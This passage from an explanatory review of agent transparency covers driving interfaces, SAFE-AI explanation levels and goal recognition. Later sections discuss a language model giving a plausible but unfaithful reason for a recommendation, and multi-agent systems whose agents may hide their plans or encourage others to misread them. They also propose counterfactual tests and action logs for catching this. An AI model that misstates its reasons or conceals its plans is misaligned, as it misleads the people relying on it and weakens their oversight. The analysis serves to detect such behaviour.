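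If the pedestrian were only 10 metres away, the car would hit them at about 26 km/h less than a second after it began to brake. "Unable to stop" would be an accurate Level 3 message, but a forecast helps only if it comes early enough for the driver to act on it. Ten seconds before reaching the van, the car could have shown "view blocked ahead, may brake suddenly", and the driver could have put down the book or told the car to slow down.

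The rest of the Level 2 message is most useful after the car has stopped, when the driver can look behind the van and judge whether the braking was justified. Until then the driver cannot check the message, whereas RoboLeader's users had messages from headquarters to check against. The driver will find the word "pedestrian" just as persuasive if the roadside camera has misidentified a bin as a person.

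### Passengers without a steering wheel

Nobody has to take over in a fully driverless car. A passenger may be able to stop the car or ask it to slow down, but otherwise the car's explanations can't improve the driving. They can make the ride less alarming and help the passenger decide whether to use the service again. Discomfort, which Pokam Meguia and colleagues measured in 2019, is therefore a more relevant outcome than take-over time.

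*Information vs situation* (2025) discusses how to balance transparency and autonomy as cars become interactive agents with some social features. This balance could differ a good deal from the one in a military control station. A passenger who hears about every pedestrian the car detects may feel less safe, even if the car handles all of them correctly. Calibrated trust still matters, because a soothing display could persuade people to ride in a car that often makes mistakes.

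### Words, method and results

The model's vocabulary was the easiest part to apply to automated driving, though its meaning changed. Driving researchers adopted the term "transparency" and the three levels, but a "Level 3" message could be a suggestion to the driver instead of a forecast by the agent.

Part of the design method carried over to automated driving. The Tongji group used the levels as a checklist and decided for each level what the robot should say and what it should show. For a car, designers also have to decide when each item should appear, which the 2014 lists do not specify. The braking example suggests forecasts before the event, a very short reason during it and a fuller explanation afterwards.

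The experimental results on the SAT model have hardly been carried over to automated driving. People in the Plan A and RoboLeader experiments had time to compare an agent's advice with other information. The driving experiments measured lane keeping, take-overs and opinions of the agent, usually without separating the effects of reasons from those of forecasts. A car designer therefore can't assume that an explanation that helped someone choose between two unmanned vehicles will help a driver who has just looked up from a book.

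## Use of the model in explainable AI

The dashboard robot in the Shanghai experiment could tell drivers why it was warning them because its designers had written the reason in advance. Many AI systems have no prewritten explanations. For example, a neural network can learn to spot tumours from thousands of scans without a programmer writing rules that someone could look up. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for making the outputs of such systems understandable to people.

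Explanation was easier when programs followed written rules. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), early systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, could explain a conclusion by listing the rules that led to it. This helped people trust the program and understand its reasoning, but such lists, which researchers have compared to soliloquies, can be far longer than anyone wants to read.

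Newer methods try to explain the decisions of systems that have no readable rules. One of them, LIME, takes a single decision by a complicated classifier, builds a much simpler model that behaves similarly for that case, and reports which features mattered most in the simpler model.

All these methods start from what an algorithm can report. Research on situation awareness offers a way to decide which explanations are worth producing, because it starts from what a person needs to know to do a job.

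### Three levels of explanation

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) makes the fullest use of this idea, expanding a preliminary version from 2020. Sanneman and Shah want explanations to improve the joint performance of a person and an AI system. They give the example of a medical imaging system that becomes more accurate but makes its errors harder for the doctor to notice.

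A more accurate system can lead to fewer correct readings if the doctor catches fewer of its errors. Suppose an older system reads 90 of 100 scans correctly and the doctor catches six of its ten errors, for a total of 96 correct. A newer system reads 94 correctly, but the doctor catches only one of its six errors, for a total of 95.

Their framework has three levels:

- Level 1, "XAI for perception", explains what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs.
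- Level 2, "XAI for comprehension", explains why it did so and what this means for its goals.
- Level 3, "XAI for projection", explains what it will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, or what would have to change to get a different result.

Sanneman and Shah illustrate the levels with a rover that searches another planet for water. It classifies rocks from photographs and decides where to drive. An engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its discoveries.

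| Level | What the engineer needs | What the scientist needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current battery level; planned path | Photograph of the rock; the rover's classification of it |
| 2 | Battery use on the current path; cost of crossing each area | Features behind the classification, such as colour; its sensitivity to light |
| 3 | How far the rover can get on its remaining battery | How it would classify the rock in different light |

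As the two columns show, the main difference from the SAT model is that Sanneman and Shah begin with each person's task. They call SAT "agent-centric" because it lists information about the agent. They consider the approaches complementary because a designer could start with a SAT display, select what each user needs and add whatever is missing.

SAFE-AI also covers systems that don't plan or act. The SAT levels suit the rover's choice of path quite well, but they have no obvious place for the features that led an image classifier to label a rock as promising.

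SAT Level 3 concerns the outcomes an agent expects. At this level, Sanneman and Shah add counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something were different. A user can reason forward from a change to its result, or backward from a desired result to the change that would produce it.

A small example shows what a counterfactual adds to a reason. Suppose the rover scores each rock from its colour and texture, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes a sample if the score reaches 0.5:

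$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{colour} + 0.4 \times \text{texture}$$

A rock with a colour value of 0.4 and a texture value of 0.6 scores 0.48, so the rover drives on. A Level 2 explanation would be that colour and texture each contributed 0.24. A Level 3 explanation would be that the rover would have stopped if the colour value had been about 0.43. The scientist now knows that the decision was close and that a photograph in better light might reverse it.

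### From a user's task to a test

Sanneman and Shah recommend using Endsley's goal-directed task analysis to find out what a user needs to know. The designer identifies the user's main goal, divides it into smaller goals, lists the decisions each one requires, and asks what the user must perceive, understand and project to make each decision.

The scientist's main goal might be to find water, and a smaller goal to choose which rocks to drill. One decision is whether to accept the rover's classification of a rock, and the scientist's column in the table is based on that decision. The designer looks for suitable explanation methods only after making this list.

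The same list supplies the questions for a SAGAT-style test of what users know about the AI system. Sanneman and Shah suggest three for the engineer:

1. What is the rover's current battery level?
2. How much power does it need to reach the next location?
3. Does it have enough to get there and carry out the scientific task?

If the battery is at 60%, and the drive will use 25% and drilling 40%, the answer to the third question is no. The second question is also about the future, so the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is no clearer here than in the SAT model.

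The test can reveal that users ignore or misunderstand an explanation, which a survey of how much they like it may miss. The 2020 review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* reports that Hase and Bansal studied how explanations affect people's ability to predict a system's behaviour, and found that the explanations people considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped.

Designers also have to decide when to show users the information they need. Sanneman and Shah distinguish "local" workload, the amount of information in one explanation, from "global" workload, the total over a period. An explanation with five facts may be easy to read once, but 20 such explanations in an hour would give the engineer 100 facts to absorb while monitoring the rover.

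SAFE-AI is a proposal, and its rover example is hypothetical. Sanneman and Shah cite the Army's experiments as evidence that transparent displays can improve comprehension and prediction, but those experiments tested SAT displays, not explanations designed with SAFE-AI.

### Goals and plans change places

Like Li and colleagues in their October 2025 design space for communicating an agent's intentions, Sanneman and Shah put an agent's goals at Level 2 instead of Level 1. The two schemes differ over planned actions:

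| Information | SAT model | Sanneman and Shah | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Constraints and reasons | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Planned actions | 1 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| Predicted outcomes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Sanneman and Shah place a planned route at Level 1 or Level 3 depending on what the system is for. If a planning program produces the route for someone else to follow, they treat it as the program's output, at Level 1. If a robot is already following the route, they treat the rest of it as a prediction of what the robot will do, at Level 3. This is sensible, but it means the same route can change level when the robot starts moving.

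Both schemes follow Endsley's levels more closely than SAT does, because knowing a goal is a kind of comprehension and knowing the next action is a kind of projection.

Li and colleagues offer more original ideas about when to change levels. They suggest that people who know a task well can infer an agent's intentions from Level 1 cues, while people new to it also need reasons and projections. A system could estimate a person's awareness from eye and head movements, add detail when awareness falls below what the task requires, and remove that detail when awareness recovers.

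This could reduce clutter, but an experienced user can infer what an agent will do only while it behaves as usual. If the agent adopts an unusual plan, the user may be confidently wrong and look at the screen as calmly as before. The system should therefore also add detail when the *agent* does something unexpected.

### Explaining someone else's goal

Some AI systems try to work out what somebody else intends. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, studied programs that watch a series of actions and infer the goal behind them, for example whether a vessel is fishing illegally. The user wants to know why the program inferred that goal.

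The researchers first studied how people explain such judgements. They asked 36 participants to watch clips of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to marked locations, and to explain which goal the player was pursuing or why other goals were less likely. They also analysed 132 predictions by expert commentators on the strategy game StarCraft.

From these explanations they built a model with Endsley's three stages, in which the observer perceives objects and positions, reasons about causes and alternatives, and projects the player's next actions. Another part of the model covers how the observer puts the result into words. The stages describe the explainer's awareness, not the contents of a display.

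People often justified an inferred goal by pointing to a single revealing action, such as the player stepping above a box to push it down. Alshehri and colleagues call this an "observational marker", and their program looks for it using weight of evidence. In its standard form, this measures how much more likely an observation is under one goal than under another:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{goal A})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{goal B})}$$

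If a player heading for goal A would step above the box 80% of the time, and a player heading for goal B only 10% of the time, the step has a weight of 3. An earlier move that was 50% likely under A and 40% likely under B has a weight of about 0.3. The program would therefore mention the step and leave out the earlier move.

The program's explanations matched human ones in more than 73% of scenarios. The program also did better than the alternatives tested in two further user studies, one on how people rated the explanations and one on decisions about illegal fishing. These results are encouraging evidence for short explanations that give the most informative fact, as RoboLeader's did when it named a single hazard. The studies did not test the three stages, because the researchers did not compare programs with and without each one.

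The game commentaries also mix reasons with forecasts. Observers frequently explained a player's goal by describing what the player would do next, so their answers to "Why?" included projections.

### Now or afterwards

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley gives transparency and explainability different roles, whereas the SAT model combines them. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, the summary of a talk on the same subject, Endsley describes display transparency as "current and prospective" and explainable AI as "primarily retrospective".

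Transparency supports situation awareness, while explanation builds a lasting mental model of how the system works. A good mental model in turn helps people understand the next situation more quickly.

Transparency would be a message from the supply robot during the journey that it is leaving the valley track because of rough ground. An explanation might come that evening, when the squad leader learns that the robot treats any road as rough if its map data is more than a day old. The leader cannot change that day's detour but will know to check the age of the map data the next day.

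A National Academies committee that Endsley chaired used the same distinction. It judged that people making decisions under time pressure will mostly depend on the live display, since they can't absorb a long explanation. When people have time to study a recommendation before deciding, explanations can affect the decision directly.

SAT Level 2 has features of both explanation and transparency, because it gives the agent's reasons but does so on the live display. The committee likewise includes a system's reasons in the information needed for transparency, and accepts that an explanation can sometimes come with or before a recommendation. The useful difference is therefore in timing and length. "Dense fog" helped RoboLeader's users because they could read it before deciding, while a full account of how RoboLeader weighed every hazard would have suited a review after the mission.

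Deciding when to explain an AI system is harder if the system keeps learning. Endsley argues that people will need more information in real time, because the system will no longer match the mental models they formed in training. The committee contrasts this with a view it attributes to Miller (2021), that operators in demanding situations will be too busy to evaluate an AI system, so most explaining has to happen before or after the mission. It recommends research to settle the question.

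Both could be right about different systems. If developers update an agent once a month, a briefing after each update might be enough. If the agent changes during a mission, the briefing will soon be out of date, and the display needs to show at least that something has changed.

The committee also describes Endsley and Jones's (2012) treatment of uncertainty, which avoids one of SAT's ambiguities. Endsley and Jones distinguish uncertainty about the data, about what the data means, about future events, and about whether a decision will have the desired result. The age of RoboLeader's report would fall under uncertainty about the data.

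### When the stated reason is not the real one

A designer can display an agent's reasons only if there is a way to find out what they are. This was fairly easy for the belief-desire-intention agents that the 2014 report considered. When someone asks about an action, a second procedure can search the agent's log and select the beliefs and goals behind that action. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* calls generating such explanations straightforward, although someone still has to decide which entries are helpful.

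Systems that learn from data usually lack such a log. Endsley (2023) points out in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that their developers often don't know which features of a situation the systems use. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) have the same problem. Such an agent may learn that turning left is worth more than turning right without keeping a record of why.

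Designers can sometimes build an agent so that the reasons for its choices are part of the calculation that produces them. The 2020 review describes a method by Juozapaitis and colleagues that splits an agent's expected reward into meaningful parts, such as finding gold and falling off cliffs. If turning left is worth 5 points for gold and −1 for cliffs, and turning right is worth 8 and −6, the totals are 4 and 2. The agent turns left because avoiding a further 5 points lost to cliffs outweighs giving up 3 points of gold.

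Another approach is to generate a reason that sounds right. Ehsan and colleagues recorded people talking through their moves in the arcade game Frogger, then trained a neural network to produce similar remarks for an agent playing the game. The remarks can be fluent and plausible, but they may not describe how the agent chose its moves, because they come from a model of how people justify such moves.

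A language model raises the same problem in a more general form, because it generates its reasons the same way it generates all its other text. The stated reason may describe what led to the answer, or it may be a good justification that had little to do with how the model reached the answer.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, calls the missing property "faithfulness", meaning that an explanation reflects the system's actual computation. The survey rightly lists faithfulness separately from usefulness, because an explanation can have either without the other.

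Suppose a language model recommends the ridge road to a squad leader "because the valley track is rough", but it was actually influenced by a note that the sergeant prefers the ridge. If the track really is rough, the leader can check the stated reason and sensibly accept the plan. But if engineers later repair the track, the leader will wrongly expect the model to recommend it, when the model will still recommend the ridge.

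An explanation that does not reflect the agent's actual reasoning can support one good decision while damaging the understanding that SAT Level 2 is meant to provide. It can also lead people to trust the agent more than is warranted. The National Academies report cites studies in which explanations encouraged reliance even though they gave people no meaningful new information. Endsley adds that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is for people to judge whether it is trustworthy.

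People also give reasons that don't match what happened in their brains, and the Frogger researchers designed their system with this in mind. Human teammates still manage to work together. But a squad leader has years of experience with how soldiers behave and where their accounts of themselves tend to be wrong, and much less experience with how a particular model behaves.

### Checking a reason

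One way to check a stated reason is to change it and run the system again:

$$\text{effect of a factor} = P(\text{choice} \mid \text{original facts}) - P(\text{choice} \mid \text{factor changed})$$

Suppose the model recommends the ridge road in 19 runs out of 20. An experimenter edits the road report to make the valley track smooth, and the model still recommends the ridge in 18 runs. The effect of the stated reason is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, which could easily be chance. The experimenter then restores the rough track and deletes the note about the sergeant, which the model never mentioned. The model now recommends the ridge in only four runs, so the note had a large effect of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

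This test can mislead when either of two factors, such as the rough ground or the sergeant's note, would be enough alone. Removing only one then changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The experimenter would also have to remove them together.

The counterfactuals that Sanneman and Shah put at Level 3 are useful here because they are predictions that an experimenter can test, such as "I would choose the valley track if it were smooth." By contrast, an explanation such as "I chose the ridge because the track is rough" describes a process that nobody can see.

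Unfaithful reasons also undermine the SAGAT-style test for explanations, which compares users' answers with the truth. The experimenter can check Level 1 answers against what the system did, and Level 3 answers against what it does when the simulation resumes. Checking Level 2 answers requires knowing why the system acted. If the answer key comes from the system's own explanation, a user who believes a false explanation will be marked correct.

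Sanneman and Shah note that a system may classify well but explain its classifications badly, and they suggest that users need to know how well it does both. SAT experiments such as those with RoboLeader and the Recommender tested whether people noticed bad advice, but not what happens when an agent gives good advice for a false reason.

### Records of what an agent did

Language-model agents now carry out long tasks in which they search for information, run programs, store notes and pass work to other agents. Raza and colleagues argue that most explanation methods still explain single outputs, but an agent's users need to follow a whole sequence of actions. An early mistake may not cause visible problems until many steps later.

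The survey proposes a "Minimal Explanation Packet", a standard record that an agent would leave after a task. It includes a summary of the plan, a log of what the agent sent to its tools and received from them, and digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change to the evidence. Like Endsley's explanations, the record covers what has already happened. The survey does not test it with users.

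Such a log can expose some false reasons. If the agent says it recommends the ridge because "the latest road report shows rough ground", but the log shows that it never opened the report, that reason cannot be right. If the agent did open the report, the log still does not establish that the report affected its choice. The log is therefore strong evidence of what the agent did, which is the subject of SAT Level 1, but only partial evidence of why.

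Several agents working together are even harder to explain. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, lists ways to make these systems transparent to people. These include showing current actions, plans, reasoning and predicted outcomes, which closely match the SAT levels. The paper also treats truthful information as central to transparency, and warns that agents with conflicting interests may hide their plans or encourage others to misread them.

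The SAT model assumes that the agent fills in the display honestly, so it offers no protection when the agent doesn't. An operator who can't make that assumption needs information from outside the agent. A tracker can confirm where the robot is, and a clock can confirm whether it arrived on time. To check the robot's reasons, someone has to change the facts and see whether it makes the same choice.
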